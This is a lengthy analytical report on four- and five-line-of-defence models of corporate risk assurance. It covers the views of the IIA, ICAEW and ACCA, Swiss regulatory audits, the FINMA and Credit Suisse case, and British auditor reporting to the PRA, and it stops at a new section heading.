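The consumer goods company Unilever has added a fourth line within the company, according to an article on the three lines from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW). Local audit teams in the countries where Unilever operates are the third line, and Corporate Audit is the fourth. The local teams decide what is significant by local standards, while Corporate Audit takes a more risk-based approach.

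This arrangement makes sense for a large group. If €2 million of stock went missing at a small national subsidiary, the loss could be serious for the subsidiary but too small to show up in the group's figures. An audit department that looked only at the biggest risks to the group would probably never visit the warehouse, but a local team might. The local team, however, would be badly placed to see that six other subsidiaries had the same fault in their stock system.

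Unlike the fourth line in Lyons's model, Corporate Audit can bring in auditors who had no part in the local work. But they are still employees, so a chief executive who can pressure one tier of internal audit may be able to pressure the other.

### Bringing in outsiders

The accountancy bodies prefer a fourth line made up of outsiders. ICAEW's *The four lines of defence* (2016), a short guide for practitioners, describes its model as essentially the three lines plus one for external assurance, which comes from the external auditor, regulators and other external bodies. ICAEW concedes that these outsiders may know the organisation less well than its internal auditors do, but says they bring a new perspective and can "not only be independent but be seen to be independent" by third parties.

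That visibility helps people who cannot inspect the company themselves. A lender deciding whether to trust a company's accounts cannot know how much freedom the internal auditors have, but it can see that an outside firm signed the opinion. The company pays that firm, however, so its independence is harder to judge.

The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) teaches a narrower version. In its student article *Four lines of defence and assurance mapping*, the fourth line is external audit alone, without regulators. ACCA also puts the board's oversight of operations in the second line, with the risk and compliance reviews, whereas Lyons puts the board in the fifth.

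Georgios Vousinas wanted a model for regulated financial institutions, as Arndorfer and Minto did, and he chose the same outsiders. Vousinas (2021), in *Beyond the three lines of defense*, gives external audit and the regulator a line each, which makes five. The regulator is the fourth and the external auditor the fifth, according to *Lines of defence for combined assurance models* (2025), a master's thesis from the University of Pretoria that reviews 50 journal articles. (The abstract of Vousinas's article mentions external audit first, so the numbers may be the other way round. Nothing much depends on the order.)

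Putting auditors and regulators in separate lines has some logic, since only the regulator can give orders and a single line obscures this difference. The Pretoria thesis suggests that the right choice depends on the industry. In mining, a health inspector's report can lead to the suspension of an operating licence, so it makes sense to give the inspector a separate line. According to the thesis, there is less need for this where regulators are less active or cannot enforce much. A split also has a drawback in banking, where Arndorfer and Minto put the auditor and the supervisor together so that they would talk to each other.

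One version, from South Africa, belongs to both families. The national governance code, named after the judge Mervyn King, calls for "combined assurance", which means coordinating everyone who provides assurance, inside and outside the company, so that together they cover the significant risks. In a 2020 article described in the thesis, Botes and colleagues interpret the fourth edition of the code (King IV) as creating five lines. External assurance providers and regulators are the fourth, and the board and its committees are the fifth.

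### How much the auditor adds on computer security

ACCA's article includes an example that shows how little a fourth line may do about a risk that has little to do with the accounts. The example is an assurance map, a table that sets out what each line does about one risk, in this case unauthorised access to the company's computer systems. ACCA rates both the likelihood and the impact of this risk as high if there are no controls.

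The first line trains staff, maintains firewalls, virus protection and back-ups, and keeps passwords and computers secure. In the second line, IT specialists review failed attempts to get into the system, and managers look for evidence that back-ups are being made. After these two lines, ACCA reduces its likelihood rating to low. The impact rating falls only to moderate or high, because the controls can do little to limit the damage once an intruder has seen sensitive information.

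Internal audit then tests the controls directly. It tries to enter the system with unauthorised passwords, checks that managers carry out their reviews regularly, and looks for evidence that every computer has current virus protection. The external auditor has a much shorter entry in the map, which is to report any weaknesses spotted while working on the financial statements and accounting systems.

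The external auditor looks for weaknesses that could make the accounts wrong, not for intruders. The auditor may well discover that the accounting system lets a junior clerk change the ledger, but may never open a poorly protected database of customers' medical records. ACCA doesn't rate the risk again after the third and fourth lines, so the map doesn't show how much either line reduces it, but the auditor's share of the reduction is unlikely to be large.

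ACCA acknowledges these limits. It explains that external auditors see the organisation only once a year and concentrate on what they need for their opinion on the accounts. A company that wants outside assurance on something else may have to arrange extra work, such as hiring a security firm to attempt a break-in. The auditor would do much more to check the value of the €20 million property loan, because that value appears in the accounts.

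A bank supervisor can examine computer security whether or not it affects the accounts, and can order the bank to improve it. The fourth line includes the supervisor in ICAEW's model and in Arndorfer and Minto's, but not in ACCA's. Two models with the same number of lines could therefore give very different protection against computer security risks.

### What "fourth line" can mean

A director who hears that "the fourth line has reviewed this" would need to ask which model the speaker means, because the reviewer could be the chief executive, an internal auditor, an outside accounting firm or a public authority. The table lists who each model adds and what they can make the company do.

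| Model | Who is added | Inside or outside | To whom they answer | What they can compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyons | Executive management (fourth) and the board (fifth) | Inside | Executives to the board; the board to shareholders | Executives can give orders to staff; the board can overrule or replace executives |
| Leech and Hanlon | The chief executive and other top executives; the board | Inside | As for Lyons | As for Lyons |
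| DeLoach | Tone of the organisation (first); executives and the board together (fifth). Internal audit becomes the fourth | Inside | Tone to nobody; the rest as for Lyons | Tone, nothing; the rest as for Lyons |
| Unilever | Corporate Audit (fourth) | Inside | Normally the board, as with other internal auditors | Nothing directly; it recommends changes |
| ACCA | The external auditor (fourth) | Outside | Shareholders | No changes to controls, but the auditor can refuse a clean opinion |
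| ICAEW | The external auditor, regulators and other external bodies (fourth) | Outside | Auditors to shareholders; regulators to the public, under the law | Regulators can order changes; auditors cannot |
| Arndorfer and Minto | External auditors and supervisors (fourth) | Outside | As for ICAEW | Supervisors can order changes; auditors cannot |
| Vousinas | The regulator and the external auditor, one line each | Outside | As for ICAEW | As for ICAEW |
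| Botes and colleagues | External assurance providers and regulators (fourth); the board and its committees (fifth) | Both | As for ICAEW and Lyons | As for ICAEW and Lyons |

Of the parties these models add, only the board and the public authorities can force a change over the chief executive's objection. Both had this power before anyone counted them as lines of defence. An extra tier of internal or external auditors does not have it.

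### Who uses these models, and whether they work

Few companies are known to have adopted any of these models. Unilever, with its two tiers of audit, is one. Many accountants also learn the four-line model in training, because it is in the syllabus for ACCA's Strategic Business Leader examination. They may later use it to map a client's risks, though that is a much smaller step than reorganising a company around it.

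Regulators have mostly stayed with three lines. The OCC in the United States defines three, as the Treliant article points out. The Pretoria thesis, however, reports a claim by Slapničar and colleagues that banks must adopt a five-line model to operate. This claim is hard to reconcile with the OCC's definition or the Basel Committee's principles, and it may refer to duties that bank boards and executives already have.

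The IIA published a draft revision of its own model in June 2019, and nearly 2,000 people commented. One of them, Leech, asked for five lines and a replacement for the word "defence", which he thought reduced risk and audit staff to a protective role and left out their part in strategy. The IIA dropped the word in 2020 but kept three lines. Its revised model shows the governing body and external assurance providers as separate actors, without giving either a line.

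South Africa has gone furthest towards making companies coordinate their internal and external assurance providers. The Johannesburg Stock Exchange requires listed companies to explain in their annual integrated reports how they have implemented combined assurance. A draft of the country's King IV governance code referred to "five lines of assurance", which a commentator on the blog First Reference welcomed as better than three. The final code, according to the thesis, names seven groups that contribute to assurance but does not sort them into lines or prescribe a model.

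King V replaced King IV for financial years starting in 2026, according to the Institute of Directors in South Africa (2025). Under Principle 12, quoted in EBnet's *King V Code on Corporate Governance*, the board should make sure that the company develops a combined assurance model covering line management, specialist functions and assurance providers. A company could meet this principle with three lines, with five, or without a lines model.

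Nobody appears to have tested whether a company with four or five lines manages risk better than a similar company with three. Of the 50 articles in the Pretoria thesis, 31 dealt with three lines, four with five lines and one with four. The other 14 did not specify a model. The thesis covers only articles in ranked academic journals, so it leaves out much of the professional literature in which Lyons, Leech and DeLoach wrote. That literature has not provided the missing evidence either. When Lyons expanded his ideas into a book, the Basel Institute on Governance's *Book review* (2016) praised the logic but noted a lack of examples of companies that had successfully put the approach into practice.

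The nearest evidence is about combined assurance, and most of it concerns investors. Donkor and colleagues found that, among selected companies on the Johannesburg exchange, those with better combined assurance tended to have shares that were easier to trade. Hoang and Phang found that combined assurance made investors more willing to invest in companies with poor financial results, but had little or no effect when results were good. These findings suggest that investors value checks by several parties when they have reason to be suspicious. They don't show that the checks prevented losses, and they concern how well companies coordinate their assurance providers rather than the number of lines.

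Another study in the thesis, by Boujelben and Medhioub, is more closely related to conduct. It found that companies with combined assurance were less inclined to avoid tax aggressively. The assurance may have restrained them, or cautious companies may be more likely to adopt it. Corporate collapses are a more important matter, and several struck companies that claimed to use combined assurance. The thesis found no study of why it had failed to give an early warning.

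## The objections to adding lines, and the replies

Many firms are already unsure how their three lines should work, which is one reason to hesitate before adding a fourth. Mabwe, Ring and Webb (2017), in *Operational risk and the three lines of defence in UK financial institutions*, found no common understanding of the model among the firms they examined. Some had split the first line into lines 1a and 1b. Because of the confusion, some roles overlapped and some risks had nobody covering them.

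Soin, Varoutsa and Taylor had similar findings from 19 interviews in financial services, reported in Enterprise Risk (2020), a magazine for risk managers. Some interviewees said people in the first line did not think of themselves as a line and just got on with their work. A number of interviewees called interpretations of the framework fluid and messy.

The IIA has given the risk of confusion as a reason not to add a line. In a footnote to its Three Lines Model of July 2020, it conceded that the board's roles logically form a line too, but did not number them "to avoid confusion".

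Regulators and companies also show little sign of wanting a longer list. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's draft guidance for deposit takers still refers to three lines, according to *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), an article by Protecht, which sells risk software. The Society for Corporate Governance, whose members are mainly company secretaries and general counsel, worried in its *Comment Letter on IIA Stakeholder Review Draft* (2026) that a passage encouraging common frameworks for assurance could make well-run companies look non-compliant. It asked the IIA to say that its model was not a benchmark or an auditing checklist. Its members would probably object more strongly to Arndorfer and Minto's list of mandatory features.

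The best reply is that a fourth line made up of outsiders creates no new department. The external auditor and the supervisor already examine the bank, so any confusion between lines 1a and 1b would be no worse than before. A bank could also hold the meetings that Arndorfer and Minto recommend without calling anyone a fourth line, but anyone who makes this reply accepts that the number of lines matters much less than the meetings.

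### Many hands on one risk

Howard Davies, the first chairman of the FSA, and Maria Zhivitskaya report the more serious argument that spreading responsibility for risk across several lines makes people less accountable and the controls less effective. The argument is about the usual three lines, but a fourth would spread responsibility further. With the €20 million property loan, the lending officer and the risk department already know that somebody else will check after them, and a fourth line would put internal audit in the same position.

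Yet Davies and Zhivitskaya also complain that there is "little external validation of the controls firms put in place", which is an argument for giving outsiders more to do. The two complaints are compatible if outsiders check the controls without taking over anyone's job.

Professional rules try to achieve this. According to Wolters Kluwer (2025), which sells audit software, the IIA's Standard 9.5 requires a head of internal audit who relies on someone else's work to document why, and internal audit remains responsible for its own conclusions. An internal auditor who accepted the external auditor's view of the property loan could not later blame the external auditor for the mistake.

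This settles who is responsible after something goes wrong, but it may not make people more careful beforehand. The IIA's 2026 draft added a safeguard, under which the board or its audit committee would oversee decisions to rely on others' work. The Society for Corporate Governance asked the IIA to clarify that this meant the general framework, not each decision. That is realistic, since directors have limited time, but a board that looks only at the framework would probably miss one careless decision.

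### The supervisor in the kitchen

Another objection is that a supervisor that joins a bank's control system will end up judging its own work. Arndorfer and Minto recognised this danger. In *The Three Lines Model*, an explainer published in December 2020, the IIA wrote that nobody can "both be responsible for something and provide independent opinion of it". The IIA was referring to internal auditors, but the same principle applies to supervisors. If a supervisor agrees that internal audit can postpone its review of property lending until next year, and the loans then go bad, the supervisor will have a motive to call the delay reasonable.

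The IIA also offers a test for whether involvement is safe. Risk staff who monitor, advise and report are doing something close to internal audit's job. Once they set limits or design policies, they are "in the kitchen making sausages" and belong to management. By this test, most of the regulatory triangle is harmless. A supervisor who tells internal auditors about problems at other banks makes no decisions for the bank, but one who helps to set the audit plan takes at least some part in them.

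The obvious fix is to keep the exchange of information and drop the joint setting of scope. The supervisor could still comment on the plan, but internal audit would decide. Companies might accept this, since the Society for Corporate Governance considers it critical that internal audit's choice of subjects fits, at least generally, with feedback from regulators and supervisors.

Some self-review would remain under any model. A supervisor that orders a bank to change a control, and later checks whether the new control works, is partly judging its own order. Somebody else therefore has to examine the supervisor, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) does some of this. Minto (2018), in *Enlisting Internal and External Financial Gatekeepers*, cites several IMF assessments, including a 2014 finding that Hong Kong's supervisor could not reject a bank's choice of external auditor or directly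 obtain the auditor's working papers. Such assessments cover a country's whole system, so they would probably not reveal that a supervisor had become too close to one bank's internal auditors.

### Shareholders, the public and the firm

External auditors work for shareholders and supervisors for the public, so it may seem wrong to count either among the firm's own defences. English law supports this objection only in part. In *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no duty of care to an investor who had relied on the audited accounts in a takeover. In a passage that Minto quotes, the court gave auditors two purposes. The first was to protect the company itself from undetected errors and possibly from wrongdoing, which is close to what people mean by a line of defence. The second was to give shareholders reliable information, so that they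 could reward, control or remove the people running the company.

The objection has more force against counting supervisors. The IIA's model, as reissued in September 2024, defines stakeholders as those with an interest in what the company does, and includes regulatory agencies and external auditors among them. The board is accountable to stakeholders, so on this view a bank answers to its supervisor and cannot use it as a tool. The interests of the bank and its supervisor can also conflict, for example when the supervisor wants the bank to hold more capital or stop a profitable type of lending. And the board can't dismiss a supervisor for poor work, as it can a head of internal audit.

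Minto made this objection easier to raise by writing on RENFORCE Blog about making supervisors and external auditors an "inherent part of the internal system of controls". In the original paper, Arndorfer and Minto were more careful and described both as formally outside the organisation. The IIA's own definition of a control could also include them, since it covers action to manage risk by management, the board "and other parties".

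A supervisor can therefore act as a control on a bank without being one of the bank's own controls. Directors who cut the internal audit budget because the supervisor visits every quarter are treating the supervisor as their employee, and its visits may not cover what internal audit would have checked.

### What outsiders get to see

External auditors and supervisors also depend on people inside the firm for much of what they know. Zhivitskaya concluded that getting accurate and complete information to the people who oversee risk is a continuous struggle even within a firm. Outsiders are unlikely to find it easier to get that information.

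Figures from a 2020 report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, which the IIA cites in its explainer, suggest that an auditor's distance from an organisation affects how much fraud it detects. Internal audit detected 15% of the reported cases of fraud and corruption, while external audit detected 4%, although 83% of the victim organisations had an outside auditor. The IIA has an interest in this comparison, which isn't entirely fair because external auditors aren't looking for modest thefts. The figures also don't measure how many people decided against fraud because an auditor was coming. Still, 4% is low if external audit is to count as a defence against fraud.

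The reply is that outsiders have sources the firm does not control. In the same report, tips uncovered 40% of cases, more than any other source. An employee who distrusts management can take a tip to the supervisor. Supervisors can also compare one bank with another, and outsiders can do their own tests, for example by picking 50 property loans and having the buildings valued again.

In 2013 the Federal Reserve encouraged its examiners to "rely on the work performed by internal auditors", according to the RENFORCE Blog, and to supplement it with continuous monitoring and an assessment of internal audit itself. This saves time when internal audit is good, but an examiner who relies on its work may also miss whatever it missed.

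### An example with invented numbers

An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose that a bank has 100 serious faults in its controls, and that staff in the three lines find 80 of them. An outside examiner who runs independent tests finds 40% of the 20 faults that the staff missed, which adds 8 and brings the total to 88. An examiner who only reads internal audit's reports can learn only of the 80 known faults, so the total stays at 80.

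If insiders find a share *p* of the faults and the outsider finds a share *q* of those they missed, together they find a share *p* + (1 − *p*)*q*. Here that is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88.

The examiner's benefit depends on *q*, which may be much lower than the examiner's general success rate. The faults that insiders miss are probably the hardest to see, and the examiner may share the insiders' blind spots. If *q* were only 10%, the examiner would catch 2 of the faults that insiders missed instead of 8. For the danger in UBS's AAA-rated securities in early 2007, *q* was probably close to zero because almost everyone trusted the same ratings.

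The calculation also illustrates the worry about shared responsibility. If the staff relax because an examiner is coming and find only 70 faults, the examiner finds 40% of the other 30, which is 12. The total is then 82, and most of the benefit of having an examiner is lost. If the staff found fewer than 67, the bank would be worse off than with no examiner.

But finding a fault does not correct it. Suppose managers correct three-quarters of the faults anyone finds, and an examiner with legal powers can force them to correct half of the rest.

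| Outsider | Faults found | Corrected | Found but not corrected | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Tests independently, cannot give orders | 88 | 66 | 22 | 12 |
| Reads internal audit's reports, can give orders | 80 | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| Tests independently and can give orders | 88 | 77 | 11 | 12 |

The examiner who only reads reports finds no new faults but gets 10 more corrected, while the one who tests independently but has no powers gets only 6 more corrected. This ranking depends on how many known faults managers already correct. If they corrected 95% of them, only 4 would be left for an examiner to force through, and independent testing would do more good.

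An external auditor resembles the examiner without powers, while a supervisor could be either of the other two. The link between internal audit and the supervisor, the newest part of Arndorfer and Minto's proposal, mostly gives the supervisor more reports to read. It is therefore likely to help more with correcting known faults than with finding new ones, unless the supervisor uses the reports to decide where to test.

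### How the internal auditors answered

The IIA does not appear to have published the comments on the model that Minto had announced on RENFORCE Blog, so the profession's answer has to come from what internal auditors wrote about their own role.

The European Confederation of Institutes of Internal Auditing (ECIIA), which had helped write the 2010 version of the three lines, came closest to the proposal. In a 2016 response to a consultation by the European Union's insurance authority, it said regulators should require "regular, structured and ongoing dialogue" between insurance supervisors and the internal auditors of the firms they supervise. Its president, Henrik Stein, said internal audit answers mainly to the board's audit committee but also shares information with external auditors and regulators. He said clear communication among all of them was vital to avoid duplication or gaps.

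These are the same three parties as in the regulatory triangle, and Stein gave much the same reason for connecting them. But the ECIIA did not mention a fourth line. It presented the three lines as the reason internal auditors can be objective, and it did not ask for supervisors to help set the scope of audits. An insurer and its supervisor could do what the ECIIA wanted by meeting every quarter.

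The IIA said less about outsiders when it revised its model in July 2020. It announced in its press release that the model "addresses the position of external assurance providers" (IIA, 2020), but the model covers their role in two short points. According to the IIA, they provide "additional assurance", either to meet legal and regulatory expectations that protect stakeholders or because management or the board has asked for it. In its December explainer, the IIA listed the model's internal focus among the things it had not changed.

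The 2020 model does require outsiders in one situation. Some heads of internal audit also run a compliance or risk function, so they can't assess it independently. If the board wants an independent opinion on that function, the IIA wrote, a qualified third party has to provide it. The IIA therefore calls for outsiders where internal audit is not independent, whereas Arndorfer and Minto wanted them mainly because each party has incomplete information.

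The IIA also disputes that outsiders are generally more independent. In the explainer, it called internal audit "fully independent" because the audit committee oversees its hiring, firing and pay, as it does for the external auditor. That claim is hard to reconcile with the IIA Switzerland survey, in which many heads of internal audit were answerable to the chief executive.

The IIA replaced the 2020 model on 8 July 2026 with a Statement of Position, a type of official pronouncement that its global board issues. On its *Statements of Position* web page, the IIA says that the new text is mainly for boards and that collaboration, coordination and reliance among the three lines improve risk coverage. The number of lines has not changed. In an accounting firm's summary, *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, Mims (2026) reports that the Statement keeps the core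 structure and covers coordination in more detail.

The change for external assurance providers is modest. In 2020 the IIA mainly described why a company might use them, and said that internal audit "may consider" their assurance. In 2026, as Mims describes it, their work needs to be coordinated with that of management, second-line functions and internal audit. Sharing plans, risk information and reports can reveal gaps and prevent duplicated work. Internal audit may help to coordinate this because it sees the whole organisation and has access to the board.

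This is probably the closest the IIA has come to Arndorfer and Minto's triangle, though it puts internal audit near the centre and mainly benefits the board. Supervisors are not on Mims's list. Under the new Statement, an external auditor could share plans with internal audit, and the supervisor might not know.

Protecht's head of risk research is sceptical about how much will change. He notes that the Statement calls internal audit the integrator of assurance but later says only that it "may facilitate" the mapping of who checks what, which he doubts will happen much in practice. He once built such a map while working in the second line, and he thinks risk staff are often better placed to do it because they work more closely with the business. He writes that a less charitable reading is that the IIA is expanding internal audit's territory. An organisation of internal auditors has an obvious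 reason to prefer a model centred on internal audit, but the same could be said of a risk specialist who prefers the second line.

### Minto's return to the subject

Minto's 2018 article, *Enlisting Internal and External Financial Gatekeepers*, addresses the problem that the fourth line was meant to solve but proposes a mostly different solution. By then, Minto was working at Germany's central bank as well as at Utrecht University. The article is about gatekeepers, private parties such as auditors who can deter wrongdoing because a firm needs their approval. Its abstract does not mention lines of defence, and the article cites the 2015 paper in one footnote.

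The law professor Reinier Kraakman set out the theory in the 1980s. As Minto summarises it, a gatekeeper can monitor and control what its corporate client does. The law can punish the company and its managers directly for wrongdoing, but it can also make the gatekeeper liable. An auditor who may have to pay for a client's false accounts has a stronger reason to examine them properly.

The theory is simplest when there is one gatekeeper, but a bank has several, and each knows something different. In Minto's terms, their knowledge is fragmented, and each may form a different and incomplete picture of the bank.

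Minto blames gatekeepers' informal dealings with each other. How much they share is largely up to them, so they are unsure what others know and expect. The law can also make sharing harder. Minto cites a 2015 IMF assessment, according to which external auditors in the United States had no safe harbour if they reported problems to supervisors. If an auditor gave a bank written notice of a violation, the bank had to tell its supervisor within 15 days. The supervisor would then learn of the violation from the bank, if it complied, rather than from the auditor.

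The most important revision replaces internal auditors with compliance staff as the insiders in the triangle. In 2018 Minto asked how supervisors, compliance staff and external auditors should deal with each other. This fills a gap in the original triangle, which gave risk and compliance staff no new route to the supervisor. It could also bring problems to light earlier, because compliance staff may see a suspicious client before the bank approves the loan, while internal auditors might not look until a year later.

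But compliance staff work for management, so they have less protection than internal auditors if they report problems to outsiders. Gatekeeper theory does not fully solve the problem of shared responsibility either. If several gatekeepers miss the same fraud, a court has to decide how much each should pay, and each can blame the others. Liability also works better on auditors than on supervisors, who are usually protected from being sued for honest mistakes.

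The 2018 article therefore avoids some of the objections to a fourth line rather than answering each one. Readers can agree that a supervisor and a bank's compliance department should talk without accepting that the supervisor is part of the bank's internal controls.

### Evidence on what works

No studies compare different numbers of lines, and most of the evidence concerns one function at a time. The fraud examiners' report found that the median loss was half as large in organisations with internal audit, and the IIA attributes the difference to internal audit. Internal audit may explain some of it, but organisations that pay for an internal audit department may also be more careful in other ways.

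A direct comparison would be difficult because most large banks use some version of the three lines and firms interpret the model so differently. One bank's second line may do the work of another's line 1b, so the number of lines is a poor guide to who checks what. Losses prevented by a control are also much harder to count than losses that occurred.

The exchange of information would be easier to test than the number of lines. A supervisor could record when internal audit found each serious fault, when the supervisor heard about it and when the bank corrected it. It could then introduce regular meetings with internal auditors at some banks a year earlier than at others, and see whether those banks corrected faults sooner. It could also count the faults that its examiners found and internal audit had missed, which would give a rough estimate of *q*.

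## Switzerland and the United Kingdom: auditors who report to the supervisor

The link between external auditor and supervisor, one side of the regulatory triangle, existed long before 2015. In Switzerland, private audit firms do much of the routine examination of banks that a supervisor's own staff would do elsewhere. British supervisors do more of this work themselves, but they meet auditors regularly, send written questions to the auditors of the largest banks, and order special reviews when something worries them.

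### The Swiss regulatory audit

A Swiss bank has two audits. The financial audit is the ordinary audit of its accounts. In the regulatory audit, a specially licensed audit firm checks whether the bank follows the supervisory rules, then reports the results to the supervisor, FINMA.

Each cycle starts with a risk analysis. According to FINMA's *Auditing of banks and securities firms*, the audit firm has four months after the end of the financial year to assess the bank's risks in every field of the audit and send FINMA the result on a standard form. FINMA sorts banks by size into five categories, with the largest in category 1. In categories 3 to 5, the audit firm follows a standard strategy, under which it audits the riskier fields more often and in more depth. In categories 1 and 2, FINMA sets the strategy in discussion with the audit firm. The auditors then audit the bank on site and report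 any irregularities to FINMA, with recommendations. A small bank with no heightened risks or significant weaknesses can ask to have on-site audits only once every two or three years.

Suppose the bank that made the €20 million property loan were a mid-sized Swiss one. If its auditors rated property lending as a high risk, they would check the valuations and limits for a sample of loans and tell FINMA what they found. FINMA might hear little about these loans for some time if the auditors rated the risk as low. Arndorfer and Minto had the same worry about internal audit's ranking of risks.

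The bank chooses the audit firm. Under a circular from FINMA (2024), the bank must report its choice at least three months before the risk analysis is due, and FINMA can order an additional audit at any time. The circular also bars the firm from "regulatory consulting" for the bank, such as designing its compliance tools or writing its internal directives, because the firm would then be auditing its own work. The firm may lend the bank's internal audit department an employee for up to six months, as long as the employee makes no decisions.

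The bank also pays the firm directly. For audits completed in 2025, FINMA reports an average rate of CHF 227 an hour for regulatory audits and CHF 125 for financial audits. Audit firms, which the banks select, accounted for 46% of what Swiss banks paid for their supervision, compared with 13% in insurance, where FINMA does most of the work itself.

### The IMF's criticisms in 2014, and what changed

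Arndorfer and Minto used Switzerland as an example in their 2015 paper. They reported that an IMF assessment of May 2014 had found significant weaknesses in Swiss supervision. FINMA gave auditors too little guidance, so a bank's treatment could depend on which audit firm it had hired. FINMA also did too few in-depth examinations of its own and lacked the staff to oversee the auditors' work, particularly at small and medium-sized banks. The IMF also objected to banks paying their auditors directly, and wanted the fees to come from a fund that banks would finance and FINMA would administer.

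Banks would still pay for audits under such a fund. The aim is to make FINMA the auditor's client, so that the auditor has less reason to soften its report. Outside testers paid by AI developers to test their models may have a similar reason to soften their findings. The fund would only partly achieve its aim if banks still chose the audit firms, because a bank could replace an auditor it found too strict.

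Since January 2015, Article 24a of the Financial Market Supervision Act (text on droit-bilingue.ch) has allowed FINMA to appoint an independent expert to examine a bank. FINMA defines the task and the bank pays. The article is a partial remedy, but it was not a response to the IMF, since the bill dates from 2013.

FINMA uses these experts, whom it calls mandataries, for specific problems rather than yearly checks. It awarded 48 mandates in 2025, up from 30 in 2024. By mid-February 2026 it had received invoices of CHF 33.2 million for them. Only some of these mandates resemble audits, because the figures also include liquidators, crisis managers and investigators of unlicensed businesses.

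Seal and O’Doherty (2025) found in *Detailed Assessment of Observance Basel Core Principles for Effective Banking Supervision*, the report of an IMF mission in late 2024, that FINMA's own resources had stayed broadly constant from 2012 to 2021 and then risen by about 10% a year. They attributed the standstill partly to industry lobbying and a political culture that favoured low-cost supervision, which had also helped to keep the work with the audit firms.

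FINMA carried out more "deep dives" in 2025, according to its *Supervisory activity by sector*. On these visits its staff deal directly with boards, risk managers and internal auditors. The visits therefore also strengthen the link between supervisor and internal audit, which Arndorfer and Minto had found to be the most one-sided. FINMA's ongoing supervision that year led it to impose extra capital requirements in 14 cases, and in seven it restricted a bank's business and banned takeovers.

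The payment arrangement has not changed. More than ten years after the IMF first proposed a fund, Seal and O'Doherty again recommended that FINMA define the auditors' work and pay for it. They regarded this as an interim step, and wrote that FINMA should over time rely much less on regulatory audits and eventually stop using them.

Besides conflicts of interest, they cite the limits of what an auditor can assess. An auditor can establish that a control exists and that the bank complies with a rule, but a supervisor also has to judge whether the bank could withstand trouble that has not happened yet. Auditors also cannot comment on failings of management, as some had pointed out in documents they gave FINMA. For example, an auditor could confirm that a bank's risk committee had met as often as the rules require, but FINMA would need its own staff to find out whether the chief executive ignored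 what the committee said.

Seal and O'Doherty also said the quality of the audits' output was mixed. FINMA's supervisors were reluctant to ask for more audits, because they expected the banks to pay higher fees and FINMA to learn nothing new. Direct instructions from FINMA might improve the output by letting supervisors ask for what they need. They would not remove the limit on judging management, which is why the IMF wants FINMA to take over the on-site work eventually.

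The law makes that harder because FINMA may examine a bank directly only if the case is complex or economically important. This is no obstacle at the systemically important banks, but FINMA has to justify each visit to any other bank.

### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse was in category 1, where FINMA worked most closely with the auditors and did the most examinations of its own. The bank collapsed in March 2023, and UBS took it over in a rescue that the authorities arranged.

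Seal and O'Doherty concluded that FINMA had clearly understood the bank's weaknesses and acted on them repeatedly, but without enough legal force, so lack of information does not seem to have been its main problem. FINMA counted 43 investigations, nine reprimands and 16 criminal charges in its own report on the case, as summarised in Sikder's *Credit Suisse Under Scrutiny* (2023).

FINMA had few ways to force the bank to change. In practice, it could use its formal powers only if a bank had broken a rule or was close to insolvency. The law also mentioned "other irregularities", but Seal and O'Doherty found no record that FINMA had ever used this provision against a bank. FINMA could not impose fines. An appeal by a bank normally suspended a corrective measure until the courts had decided. One systemically important bank, which the IMF did not name, contested an extra capital requirement from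 2016 to 2024 before the Federal Supreme Court ruled in FINMA's favour.

An auditor's report could have done little about any of this. The Credit Suisse case most resembles the row in the invented 100-fault example where an outsider tests independently but cannot give orders, even though the outsider here was a public authority. Arndorfer and Minto counted on the supervisor to provide the enforcement power that auditors lack, but the Swiss supervisor had too little of it.

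The parliamentary inquiry covered the government, FINMA, the central bank and the Federal Audit Oversight Authority (FAOA), which licenses and inspects audit firms. It found no misconduct by the authorities that had caused the collapse, according to the Swiss Parliament (2024). That finding concerns only the authorities, so it does not settle how well the audit firms, which are private companies, had worked. A system that relies this heavily on auditors needs oversight of both the auditors and the body that inspects them. The Swiss Parliament also published a report on how the FAOA had checked whether KPMG and PwC met their legal duties, professional standards and FINMA's requirements at Credit Suisse.

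The inquiry also criticised FINMA over the "regulatory filter", a 2017 concession on how Credit Suisse calculated the capital of its parent bank. FINMA (2024) said it understood this criticism and welcomed the recommendation to give it more powers. FINMA made the concession itself, so better reports from auditors would not have prevented it.

The first of two sets of reforms since then concerns the auditors. The FAOA signed an agreement with FINMA in December 2025 to work together and share information (FAOA, 2026). The FAOA inspects audit firms and FINMA receives their reports on banks, so each may know something about a firm's work that the other does not. In January 2026 the FAOA also merged its departments for financial and regulatory audits.

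The second and larger strand is about powers. On 12 August 2026 the Swiss government, the Federal Council, opened a consultation on changing the Banking Act and the Liquidity Ordinance, which was set to run until 19 November 2026. According to the law firm CMS, the drafts would extend FINMA's powers, tighten the rules on governance and crisis preparation, and give banks more access to central bank liquidity. A new senior managers' regime, modelled on the British one, would apply to the more complex banks. FINMA (2026) supports the drafts, puts particular weight on preventive powers, and wants the government to adopt the drafts as one package. According to the Federal Council's *Too-big-to-fail regulations* (2026), the changes to the Ordinance will take effect only after Parliament passes the changes to the Act.

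### What British auditors must tell the supervisor

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of British banks and insurers. It hears from their auditors in three ways.

The first is a legal duty to report. Under regulations made in 2001, an auditor who reasonably believes that a bank may have broken a requirement, or may not be able to continue in business, must tell the regulators if the matter could be of material significance to them. Arndorfer and Minto explain that a matter is normally of material significance if its nature or financial impact makes it likely to need investigation. A single mistake in valuing the €20 million loan would probably not qualify. If lending officers had skipped valuations for years, causing the bank to overstate its capital, the auditor would have to report it. The Financial Services and Markets Act gives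 auditors legal protection when they make such reports.

The duty works only if the auditor notices the problem and judges it to be serious. The second channel, written reports, depends less on this. The PRA proposed them in February 2015, together with rules for using its new power to discipline auditors. For these reports, the PRA asks the auditor of a large bank specific questions, such as how managers estimated losses on loans, and the auditor answers in writing as part of the yearly audit. According to *Economic Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Reporting to Bank Supervisors* (Balakrishnan, De George and colleagues, 2020), the threshold was £50 billion of assets, so most banks were outside the scheme.

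The third is meetings, which the PRA must plan to hold at least once a year with the auditors of certain firms. There were 38 such firms in 2025/26, and the PRA met each firm's auditor at least once. A 2013 code of practice covers what the PRA and auditors share, and information goes both ways, as Arndorfer and Minto wanted.

### Skilled persons

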